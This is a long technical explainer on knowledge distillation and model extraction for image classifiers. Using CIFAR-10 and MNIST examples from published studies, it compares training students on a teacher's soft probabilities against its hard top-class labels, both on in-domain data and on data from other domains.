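# Soft Labels and Hard Labels in Distillation When the Student's Data Come from Another Domain

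## Two kinds of label and two kinds of training data

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual purpose. In that paper, the teacher is a very large model or an ensemble that requires too much computation to serve many users, and the student is a small model meant to perform nearly as well.

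Model extraction uses much the same training procedure without the cooperation of the teacher's owner. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers collects enough of these pairs to train a copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this to models hosted by BigML and Amazon Machine Learning, two commercial services that returned confidence values with their predictions. They also showed that leaving out these values did not prevent harmful extraction.

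The teacher computes a probability for every class, and the student can train on all of these probabilities (the soft label) or only on the most probable class (the hard label). Whoever trains the student also chooses the inputs the teacher labels, which may or may not resemble the teacher's training data. The two choices are separate, but the interesting cases are those in which one affects the other.

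### One image through a classifier

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They are colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It is also the standard target in research on extraction. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 38 used CIFAR-10.

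Suppose a photograph of a cat goes into a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last layer produces ten numbers, one per class, which can be of any size and either sign. These are the scores, or logits. A function called the softmax turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities, as in this invented example:

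| Class | Score | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 4 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0.833 | 0.251 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0 |
| Deer | 1 | 0.015 | 0.092 | 0 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0 |

Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that this may leave little for a student to learn from in the other probabilities. Distillation therefore uses a higher temperature to spread the probability more evenly. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the hard label is the same at every temperature.

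The trainer can apply a temperature without the teacher's scores by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) write the operation this way in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. It works because the logarithm of a probability equals the score minus a constant that is the same for all classes of one image, and the softmax cancels such a constant. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) use the same fact in *Data-Free Model Extraction* to recover close approximations of the scores. An outsider who receives the full probability vector therefore has almost everything that the last layer computes.

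### What the student minimises

Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output lies from the target. Write $q_k$ for the student's probabilities and $t_k$ for the target. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k t_k \log q_k$. With a hard label every term but one vanishes, and with a soft label all of them stay:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_c \qquad\qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

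Here $c$ is the teacher's top class. Many papers replace the soft loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$. The two losses differ by a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so they have the same gradient with respect to the student's parameters.

Suppose two half-trained students both give the cat photograph a 0.6 probability of being a cat. The first puts 0.3 on dog and the second puts 0.3 on truck, and each spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other eight classes. Both have a hard-label loss of 0.51. Their soft-label losses at temperature 1 are 0.80 and 1.14, and the lowest possible value is 0.67. Only the soft-label loss penalises confusing cats with trucks more than confusing them with dogs.

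The difference is clearer in the gradient, which determines each training step. At temperature 1, the gradient with respect to the student's score for class $k$ is $q_k - t_k$, where $q_k$ is the student's probability for that class and $t_k$ is the label's. A step on the hard label lowers every score except the one for cat, whereas a step on the soft label raises the second student's dog score, because that student gives dog a probability of 0.0125 and the teacher gives it 0.113.

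Hinton and colleagues compute the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same raised temperature $T$. They show that when $T$ is high compared with the scores and both sets of scores average zero, the gradient for class $k$ approaches $(z_k - s_k)/(KT^2)$, where $z_k$ is the student's score, $s_k$ is the teacher's, and $K$ is the number of classes. The student is then copying the teacher's ten scores directly, and an error on truck counts as much as an error of the same size on cat. The temperature therefore sets how much of the training signal comes from classes to which the teacher gives little probability.

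### Distillation beside extraction

*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) treats distillation as a special case of extraction in which the trainer also has the teacher's training data, structure and internal activations.

| | Classic distillation | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the student | Usually the teacher's owner | An outsider who can send queries |
| Why | A smaller model that is cheaper to run | To escape fees or query limits, or to prepare other attacks on the teacher |
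| Inputs | The teacher's training set, or a separate transfer set | Proxy data, real or generated |
| What the trainer can see | The whole model | The top class, some or all probabilities, occasionally more |
| What counts as success | Good performance for the student's size | High accuracy or fidelity from few queries |

The last row follows *CaBaGe* (2024), a paper on extraction with generated images. The motives in the second row come from *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on extraction and defences against it. For instance, an outsider who wants to fool the teacher with doctored inputs can design them on the copy, whose weights they can inspect, and then try them on the original.

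These are typical cases, and real ones can mix features from different columns. Truong and colleagues point out that owners sometimes distil without the original data because it is too large or confidential. Extraction doesn't always mean hard labels, either. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of access: the top class, the top class with its probability, the few highest classes with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw scores.

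### Four grades of proxy data

Proxy data are the inputs used to train the student in place of the teacher's own training set. Describing how much they differ from that set requires a definition of domain, which Oliynyk and colleagues take from transfer learning research. A domain consists of a feature space (the form of the inputs, such as 32-by-32 colour images) and a probability distribution over that space (which of those images occur, and how often). Their survey sorts proxy data into four grades.

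Original data are the teacher's own training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that means the CIFAR-10 training images.

Problem-domain data come from a distribution close to that of the original data. In later experiments, *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) used CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs of the same ten classes, as its problem-domain data.

Non-problem-domain data share only the type of content with the problem domain, so they can be any images for an image model or any text for a text model. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, one example is Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits, because none of its images belong to a CIFAR-10 class.

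Artificial data are inputs that the trainer generates, ranging from random noise to the output of an image generator. *Attackers Can Do Better* used a diffusion model to make pictures resembling the ten classes. The survey does not rank artificial data against the other grades, because their usefulness depends on how the trainer makes them.

Original data are in-domain, meaning they come from the distribution the teacher trained on. The other grades are out-of-domain, though problem-domain data may be only slightly so.

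Truong and colleagues measured how much the source of the training images affects a student's accuracy. Their teacher classified 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and they trained each student on the teacher's soft labels for up to 50,000 images from a single source. The student trained on CIFAR-10 itself reached 95.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.6% with SVHN, 37.2% with MNIST (a set of greyscale handwritten digits), and 10.0% with random noise, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

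Accuracy also declined with hard labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the teacher returned only its top class, and students trained on 45,000 images reached 95.3% with CIFAR-10, 89.4% with CINIC-10 and 77.1% with the diffusion images. The two sets of figures can't be used to judge which kind of label is better, because the students also differed in other ways. For example, the hard-label students started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

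The grade of the data does not fully determine the student's accuracy, either. When Truong and colleagues repeated their test with a teacher that reads house numbers, a student trained only on random noise reached 84.1% accuracy. They suspect that digits are an easier task. The boundaries between grades are also unclear. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, which would make it non-problem-domain data, but both sets come from one larger collection, and a student trained on CIFAR-100 reached 93.5%. In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues had to decide several such cases. They count images from the teacher's dataset as original even if the teacher never saw them, and an attack as data-free even if its image generator learned from real photographs.

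### Accuracy and fidelity

Let $S(x)$ and $F(x)$ be the top classes that the student and the teacher give to an input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. On $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = F(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy compares the student with the truth, fidelity with the teacher, right or wrong. Ten images are enough to separate them:

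| Images | Correct class | Teacher | Student | Adds to accuracy | Adds to fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Cat | Cat | Cat | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Cat | Cat | Dog | No | No |
| 8–9 | Dog | Cat | Dog | Yes | No |
| 10 | Deer | Horse | Horse | No | Yes |

A student with 80% accuracy and 70% fidelity beats a teacher with 70% accuracy, and students do beat their teachers in practice. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, one teacher had 91.76% accuracy, and a larger student trained on the teacher's hard labels for CIFAR-10 images reached 96.29% accuracy but only 91.95% fidelity. Students in those experiments matched their teachers' correct answers far more often than their errors. In one pair with identical architectures, the rates were 98% and 21%.

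Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs accuracy and would rather not copy the teacher's mistakes, while someone preparing an attack on the teacher needs a student that makes the same mistakes. Perfect fidelity is hard to achieve. When Jagielski and colleagues gave a student the teacher's exact training set, from a collection of clothing pictures called Fashion-MNIST, fidelity reached only about 93.4%. They attributed the gap to chance in training, such as the random starting weights.

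Fidelity needs no correct labels, so one can compute it on any inputs, and a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows the test set. The Fashion-MNIST students agreed with their teacher on only about 60% of random inputs, which is misleadingly low. Fidelity on the diffusion images in *Attackers Can Do Better* was misleadingly high. One student agreed with the teacher on 90.8% of held-out diffusion images, but on 78.8% of real CIFAR-10 test images. Measuring what a student has learned about the teacher's task requires test inputs from the teacher's own domain, whatever the student trained on.

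### Three targets

The word "hard" causes trouble in this literature. Hinton and colleagues mean by "hard targets" the correct classes that come with the dataset. *I Stolenly Swear* means by "hard label" the class that the teacher puts first. Three different targets are in play:

- the true label, which comes from the dataset and owes nothing to the teacher;
- the teacher's hard label, which may be wrong;
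- the teacher's soft label, of which the hard label is the largest entry.

Classic distillation often combines the true label with the teacher's soft label. Hinton and colleagues add a cross-entropy with the true label to the soft-label loss, usually at a considerably lower weight, and multiply the soft-label loss by $T^2$ so that changing the temperature $T$ does not upset the balance between the two terms. Extraction with data from another domain cannot use the true-label term, because a photograph of a house number has no correct class among classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Truong and colleagues drop the term for this reason. The teacher still gives such an image a soft label, which is its softmax distribution over the ten classes, and a hard label, which is the class with the highest probability.

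Comparing soft labels with true labels changes both the source of the target and its form. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on a tenth of ImageNet, using a teacher that had learned from a billion Instagram pictures. A student trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 81.9% top-5 accuracy on test images, while one trained on the teacher's probabilities reached 82.7%. The improvement could come from the teacher choosing better top classes or from the probabilities behind them. Without a third student trained only on the teacher's top class, we can't tell which.

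The cleaner test holds the teacher, the student and the inputs fixed and changes only the form of the label. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues report that every paper in their review that compared hard labels with probabilities got better students from probabilities. One would expect this, since a trainer can compute the hard label from the soft one by taking the class with the largest entry, but can't recover the soft label from the hard one. A student that does worse with soft labels on data from another domain would therefore need explaining.

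## Distillation on the teacher's own data

The evidence for soft labels comes mostly from experiments in which the teacher and student share a domain. The original distillation paper includes two, one on speech and one on handwritten digits.

### A speech model and a missing digit

The speech model of Hinton and colleagues was a version of the one behind Android voice search. It assigns each short frame of sound to one of 14,000 classes. The full training set held about 2,000 hours of English, or 700 million examples. The experiment kept 3% of them, about 20 million, and trained the same network on that fraction twice:

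| Training data | Target | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | True label | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% | True label | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% | Soft label | 65.4% | 57.0% |

The network trained on true labels severely overfit the small sample. Its test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so the experimenters had to stop training early. With soft labels, test accuracy settled at 57.0% without early stopping.

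The 12.5-point gain is over true labels, which came from aligning each recording with its known transcript. The soft labels came from a model trained on the full set, so they also carried some information about the 97% that the student never saw. As in the ImageNet test by Jagielski and colleagues, no student trained on the teacher's top class alone, so the gain doesn't measure how much soft labels improve on the teacher's hard labels.

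The second experiment used MNIST. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained on true labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3. Most came from a single constant, the bias that the network adds to its score for 3, which was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors and left only 14 on 3s, so the student recognised 98.6% of a digit it had never seen. (They chose 3.5 because it gave the best test result, which flatters the figure a little.)

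This experiment also had no hard-label student, but one would probably not have learned to recognize 3s. A teacher this accurate almost never ranks 3 first on an image of another digit, so its hard labels would have included almost no 3s. The soft-label student must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities in the teacher's outputs. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million for 3 and one in a billion for 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. From these ratios over thousands of images, a student can learn what makes a shape resemble a 3.

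The ratios matter for individual images as well as for classes. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained students on soft labels for 65% of the examples that a teacher had seen. A control run shuffled the data within each class, so that each input carried the soft label of another input from its class. When the teacher had seen 15,000 or 50,000 examples, students trained on intact pairs and shuffled pairs did about equally well. With 100,000 or 200,000, the students trained on intact pairs did better and began to reproduce the teacher's function.

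### One draw, or its probability

One reason soft labels help is that some classes resemble each other. The other is statistical, and Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) worked it out in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*.

Suppose that 80% of photographs that look like a certain blurred one show a cat and 20% show a dog. These are the photograph's true class probabilities, $p^*$. The dataset has only one label for it, which is in effect a single draw from $p^*$. If a half-trained student assigns 0.6 to cat and 0.3 to dog, its loss is 0.51 when the label is cat and 1.20 when it is dog. The average over many draws is 0.65, but training uses only one. Using the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 as the label gives a loss of 0.65 every time.

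Let $\ell_k(x)$ be the student's loss on input $x$ when the class is $k$. The quantity that training should reduce is the expected loss on new data, called the risk:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k p^*_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)\Big]$$

Averaging the loss over a training sample estimates $R$ without bias, whether the labels are draws or true probabilities. The spread of the two estimates differs. The variance of the loss on one drawn example splits into two parts:

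$$\operatorname{Var}[\ell_y(x)] = \operatorname{Var}_x\Big[\sum_k p^*_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(\ell_y(x)\mid x)\big]$$

The first part comes from which inputs happened to be sampled, and the second from the draw of each label. Using true probabilities removes the second part. This doesn't help if every input has only one possible class, or if the student's loss is the same for all the possible classes. Menon and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known probabilities, using training sets of 5 to 500 examples. The accuracy advantage was clearest in the small sets and shrank as the sets grew.

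Lower variance does not always produce a better final student. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, with a student that sees only some of the teacher's input features. They proved that training on the teacher's predictions leads to the same student as training on true labels, but with less noise. This difference in noise grows with the variance of the labels and almost vanishes when labels are nearly certain. Consistent with this, the distilled student in their test with small language models needed fewer training steps on every subset of the text, and the reduction was largest where the next word was hardest to predict. They also cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which, given enough data, a distilled student did no better than the same model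 trained on true labels, even with the best choice of teacher.

These results are compatible with the speech experiment, because the finished student's improvement depends on how much information the teacher provides beyond the student's own examples. When Xie and colleagues fix the dataset, their teacher is trained on the same examples as the student and has no further information to provide. The ideal teacher of Menon and colleagues provides the true probabilities, and the speech teacher was trained on 33 times as much data as its student.

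### When the probabilities are wrong

Real teachers only estimate $p^*$. Let $p$ be the teacher's soft label, $N$ the number of training examples, and $\tilde R$ the student's average loss on those labels. Menon and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}\Big[\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)\Big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert p(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\Big)^2$$

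The first term shrinks as the student gets more examples, but the second, the teacher's own error, does not. This error combines bias (the teacher is wrong on average) and variance (another training run would have given different probabilities). A more complex teacher usually has less bias and more variance, so the best teacher balances the two. The proof assumes that teacher and student train on separate samples from the same distribution. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a teacher with poor probabilities may still do well.

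The theorem accepts any valid distribution as a label, including the teacher's hard label. A hard label doesn't vary through random draws either, because a fixed teacher gives the same photograph the same top class every time. For the blurred photograph, a hard label of cat always gives a loss of 0.51, which is 0.14 too low. The variance argument therefore explains only why soft labels beat randomly drawn labels. Any advantage soft labels have over the teacher's own top class has to come from the second term, that is, from probabilities nearer to the truth.

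Soft labels aren't always nearer to the truth than hard labels. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2), the hard label (1, 0) is 0.28 away. A soft label of (0.7, 0.3) is only 0.14 away, but one of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.42 away, farther than the hard label. If the photograph could only show a cat, the hard label would be exactly right and no soft label could improve on it. This distance concerns the loss, but a student with poor probabilities can still put the right class first.

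Menon and colleagues also tested the condition directly. On artificial two-class data, they built a family of teachers that gave every input the same top class but different probabilities. For a true probability of 0.75, the teachers' values ranged from 0.502, which is nearly flat, to 0.96, which is close to a hard label. Students did best with the undistorted probabilities and worse with sharper or flatter ones. Since the top class never changed, the worse results with sharper probabilities are good evidence that students learn more from accurate probabilities than from the top class alone. The worse results with flatter probabilities show that softness alone isn't the benefit.

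The same pattern was less clear with real images. Menon and colleagues trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probability estimates got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, improved the teacher's probabilities by using Bayesian teachers, which average the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights. This averaging tends to make a network less overconfident. For one teacher-student pair on CIFAR-100, switching to a Bayesian teacher raised the teacher's accuracy from 75.41% to 75.67% and the student's from 69.36% to 73.63%. Converting the original teacher into a Bayesian one, which takes less compute, lowered its accuracy to 74.83% but still raised the student's to 72.52%.

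Their theory also implies that errors in soft labels do the most harm for unlikely classes, even on familiar data. If the teacher's probabilities equal the true ones plus random noise with mean zero and variance $\nu$ for every class, then at the best student, class $k$ contributes noise to the training step in proportion to $\nu/p^{*2}_k$ with soft labels and $1/p^*_k$ with drawn labels. The soft label is therefore the noisier target for any class whose true probability is below $\nu$.

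Hinton and colleagues had a similar worry about very low scores, which the teacher's training hardly constrains. When their MNIST student had only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. They took this as a sign that ignoring the lowest scores can help.

### Soft labels against the teacher's top class

Few in-domain experiments compare soft and hard labels from the same teacher, and not all of them favour soft labels. The clearest exception is in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), which trained image transformers using a convolutional teacher trained on the same ImageNet data. The largest student reached 81.8% accuracy without a teacher, 81.8% with soft labels and 83.0% with hard labels. Hard labels also beat soft labels by 1.1 and 2.1 points for two smaller students. The losses also included the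 true label, and the soft version had a temperature and a mixing weight to set, so other settings might have narrowed the gap. The teacher labelled each cropped or altered version of an image separately, so the hard label could differ between versions. *One Student Knows All Experts Know* (2022) repeated the comparison on ImageNet with other models and got 75.7% with soft labels and 75.4% with hard labels.

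*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) took its probabilities from human annotators who disagreed. Students trained on the full spread of answers were more accurate than students trained on answers reduced to a single label on one of three datasets, with no clear difference on the other two. The students with soft labels could also train longer before overfitting.

A hard label can also help by discarding noise. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) analyses a linear classifier that learns from partly wrong labels and then retrains on its own predictions. Most of the improvement came from using those predictions as hard labels.

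### Why a small student needs fewer neurons

Menon and colleagues' argument is about how well a sample represents the risk. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) asked instead how large the student has to be.

Their student has one hidden layer and sorts inputs into two classes. Training changes only the hidden layer, and after every step a projection keeps each neuron's weights within a set distance of their random starting values. The teacher is an idealised network of unlimited width that classifies every training input correctly, with a margin of at least $\gamma$. A small $\gamma$ means the classes are hard to separate.

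The theorem gives a number of neurons that is enough to bring the classification error on the training data, averaged over the training steps, below a target $\varepsilon$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, this number is on the order of $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ for soft labels and $1/\gamma^4$ for hard labels, where $\gamma$ is the margin. With a 5% error target, reducing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the soft-label number by 100 and the hard-label number by 10,000. The soft-label number is larger only for very strict targets, where $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\gamma^2$. The theorem doesn't show that either number is necessary, so it doesn't rule out a small student that learns well from hard labels.

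The reason is how far the weights must move. The loss on a hard label keeps falling as the student's score for that class grows, so training keeps raising the score. A soft label corresponds to a definite score, and training stops changing the student's score once it reaches that value. In the proof, soft-label training can keep each neuron within $1/\sqrt m$ of its start, where $m$ is the number of neurons, while the distance allowed for hard labels grows as $1/\gamma$. The random starting weights already provide useful features, and a student keeps those features if its weights stay close to where they started.

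The ideal teacher is right on every training input, so its hard labels are the same as the true labels. The theorem therefore compares soft and hard labels that have the same top class, which the speech experiment didn't do. The experiments accompanying the theorem used true labels as hard labels. The task was to tell whether an MNIST digit is greater than 4, and the teacher had 512 hidden neurons. An easier version left out 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easily confused.

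| Hidden neurons in student | Easier set, hard | Easier set, soft | All digits, hard | All digits, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.19% | 97.67% | 95.77% | 96.58% |
| 6 | 96.84% | 97.26% | 95.33% | 96.00% |
| 4 | 93.04% | 95.83% | 88.84% | 95.62% |

Soft labels make a large difference only for the smallest student, and the difference is greatest on the harder task. The teacher was 98.34% accurate on all digits, so using its top classes as hard labels would probably have given results close to those in the hard-label columns. When Mandal and colleagues trained deeper networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, the advantage of soft labels similarly grew as they added noise to the pictures.

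### How true labels correct a teacher

Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, explain why the small true-label term in classic distillation helps when the teacher makes mistakes. They consider two classes and a student wide enough to behave like a linear model and to fit every training example. Let $\rho$ be the weight on the soft label and $1-\rho$ the weight on the true label. At a temperature of 1, the student's probability for the first class on a training input settles at

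$$q = \rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,y$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability for that class and $y$ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the teacher gives cat only 0.1. With 10% of the weight on the true label, the student settles at 0.19. With half the weight there it settles at 0.55 and gets the answer right. However wrong the teacher is, the correct class never falls below $1-\rho$.

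Ji and Zhu's theorem extends this from single inputs to the student as a whole. It compares the direction in which training moves the student's weights with the direction that would reproduce the true class boundary, and gives a formula for whether a small share of true labels brings the two closer. In their experiments, true labels helped until about the point where the teacher became more accurate than the best student trained on true labels alone. The drawback of true labels is that a student needs more data to fit them, because they jump from 0 to 1 at the class boundary, where the teacher's probabilities change smoothly.

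The teacher's hard label can't serve this purpose. For the misjudged cat, it is 0 because the teacher's top class is wrong. Giving it half the weight moves the student from 0.1 to 0.05, further from the right answer. The teacher's hard label has the same jump at the boundary as a true label but contains no information from outside the teacher.

Retraining a model on its own top classes can improve its accuracy when the given labels contain errors. In one example from *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024), accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67%. The model had learned a boundary that ignored many of the wrong labels, so its predictions on the training data were more accurate than the labels it had started from. But when the model misclassifies an input, the hard label it produces is also wrong.

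### What depends on a shared domain

Menon and colleagues' bound relies on the shared domain in two ways. First, it averages the teacher's error over inputs from the student's test distribution, so good probabilities on those inputs don't guarantee good probabilities on others. Second, it treats the student's training loss as an estimate of its test loss, which fails when the training inputs come from another distribution, even if every label is perfect. This second problem affects hard labels as much as soft ones.

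The closeness condition also assumes that true class probabilities exist, but a photograph that belongs to none of the teacher's classes has neither true class probabilities nor a true label that could correct the teacher. Mandal and colleagues' theorem requires a teacher that is right on every training input and covers the student's error only on those inputs, though it involves no distribution. The missing 3 is a milder case than it looks, because the teacher had seen 3s even though the student hadn't, and every image the teacher labelled was a digit of a kind it knew.

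Freedom from random draws survives any change of domain, but the soft label shares that advantage with the teacher's hard label.

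## Why probabilities can mislead on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on handwritten digits has ten outputs, which add up to 100% for any image. Given a photograph of a dog, it must still divide the 100% among the digits, because it has no output for "not a digit".

Training a digit classifier doesn't constrain how it divides probability among the ten digits for an image of a dog, because the loss compares outputs with labels only on images of digits. The probabilities for the dog therefore depend on how the trained layers happen to respond to images unlike the training images, and partly on the random initial weights. Keeping only the top class discards much of this arbitrary part, along with anything useful in the other nine probabilities.

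### A dog among the digits

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs to an MNIST classifier that misread only 1.69% of test digits. The classifier gave its top digit an average probability of 87% on the photographs and 91% on images of random Gaussian noise. Both averages were higher than the 86% it gave on the test digits it misread.

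The paper attributes these high figures to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. If nine of the ten scores are equal, the tenth needs to be only about 4.1 higher to get a probability of 87%. Still, when one real digit and one photograph were picked at random, the digit had the higher top probability about 95% of the time. A lower top probability is therefore some evidence that an input is unfamiliar, and a hard label also discards that evidence.

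Another training run could produce different probabilities for the same dog. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equal in-domain performance can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs because of choices as arbitrary as the random seed.

Some of the output does reflect the task. Layers that respond to curves and strokes in digits may respond to the outline of a dog as well, and the student of Truong and colleagues that learned to read house numbers from random noise must have got its knowledge from outputs of this sort. It helps to write the soft label as a sum:

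$$p = t + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the target that would most help accuracy on digits if the student trained on this image, and $\varepsilon$ is the label noise. Nobody can observe $t$ for a photograph of a dog, and it may differ between students. We use it only to ask which label is closer to $t$.

The noise is sometimes predictable. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer. For a classifier, that answer is close to the class frequencies in the training data, such as about 10% for each digit in a digit classifier. The pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text, with exceptions such as inputs designed to fool the network.

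Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The constants that each layer adds then largely determine the output. This is compatible with the 87% average if confidence usually drifts only partway, falling below its level on real digits but staying far above 10%.

### When rounding costs less than noise

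Suppose there are only three classes and the most useful target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The hard label for class 1 is (1, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the target is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$, which is the cost of rounding. Whether the soft label does better depends on the noise:

| Teacher's soft label | Soft label's error | Hard label's error | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.015 | 0.14 | Soft |
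| (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) | 0.155 | 0.14 | Hard, narrowly |
| (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) | 0.26 | 1.34 | Soft, by far |

Squared distance is a reasonable measure here because, at temperature 1, replacing the ideal label with another changes the student's gradient by exactly the difference between the two labels.

In the third row, noise has made class 3 the most probable. Rounding then gives the hard label (0, 0, 1), which has a much larger error than the soft label. Hard labels do better only if the noise is large but seldom changes which class is most probable.

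For this target, the soft label's error can't exceed 0.24 as long as class 1 stays on top, so the hard label's error can be at most 0.10 lower. In the third row, where the top class flips, the hard label's error is 1.08 higher. Even if the soft label had its maximum error on every other input, hard labels would have a higher average error once more than about one input in twelve flipped like the third row.

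Rounding to a hard label helps over a wider range of noise when the target is nearly certain. For a target of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), rounding adds a squared error of only 0.004, and almost any noise that doesn't change the top class adds more. Such a target is plausible for a clear picture of a cat from another collection, but much harder to justify when a digit classifier is given a picture of a dog.

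Flattening is also a form of noise. If drift towards the class frequencies turns the original target into (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), the soft label's error is 0.18, which is larger than the hard label's. The trainer can counter this without switching to hard labels by using a temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. The hard label is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

### Many queries instead of one

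A student trains on thousands of inputs, so an error on one label matters less than the errors that remain after averaging. Take $n$ similar images for which the most useful target is about the same. Let $b$ be the part of the noise that they all share and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the part that differs independently from image to image. The average soft label $\bar p$ then has an expected squared error of

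$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar p - t\rVert^2 = \lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging more queries reduces only the random part of the soft label's error. Suppose the expected soft-label error is 0.155 in the second row, where the hard label narrowly wins. If all of that error is random, averaging two queries halves it to 0.078, and the soft label again has the lower error. If the error instead comes entirely from the teacher overrating class 3 in the same way on every photograph, it stays at 0.155 however many queries are averaged.

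Averaging over more images doesn't remove the hard label's rounding error either. If class 1 has the highest probability for every image, the average hard label is still (1, 0, 0), with an error of 0.14. But this may have no effect on accuracy, since a student that learns (1, 0, 0) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) picks the same class.

Over many images, however, random flips of the top class can restore some of the probabilities that hard labels discard, even if a flip looks harmful for a single image. For example, if the right target is 70% class 1, 20% class 2 and 10% class 3, and noise puts each class on top for that share of the images, the hard labels average out to exactly the right target.

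Much of the noise on unfamiliar inputs is probably systematic. The drift that Kang and colleagues describe moves the teacher's predictions for different images towards the same answer. Even the part of the noise that depends on the random seed is fixed once the teacher is trained, and it may shift the predictions for a whole group of similar images in one direction.

The two kinds of label can also disagree about which class should win. Here are five similar images that a student can't tell apart:

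| Images | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Class 1 |
| Two | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Class 2 |
| Average soft label | 0.252 | 0.590 | 0.158 | |
| Average hard label | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |

A student that must give the same prediction for all five inputs minimises its cross-entropy by predicting the average of their labels. It therefore favours class 2 when trained on the soft labels and class 1 when trained on the hard labels.

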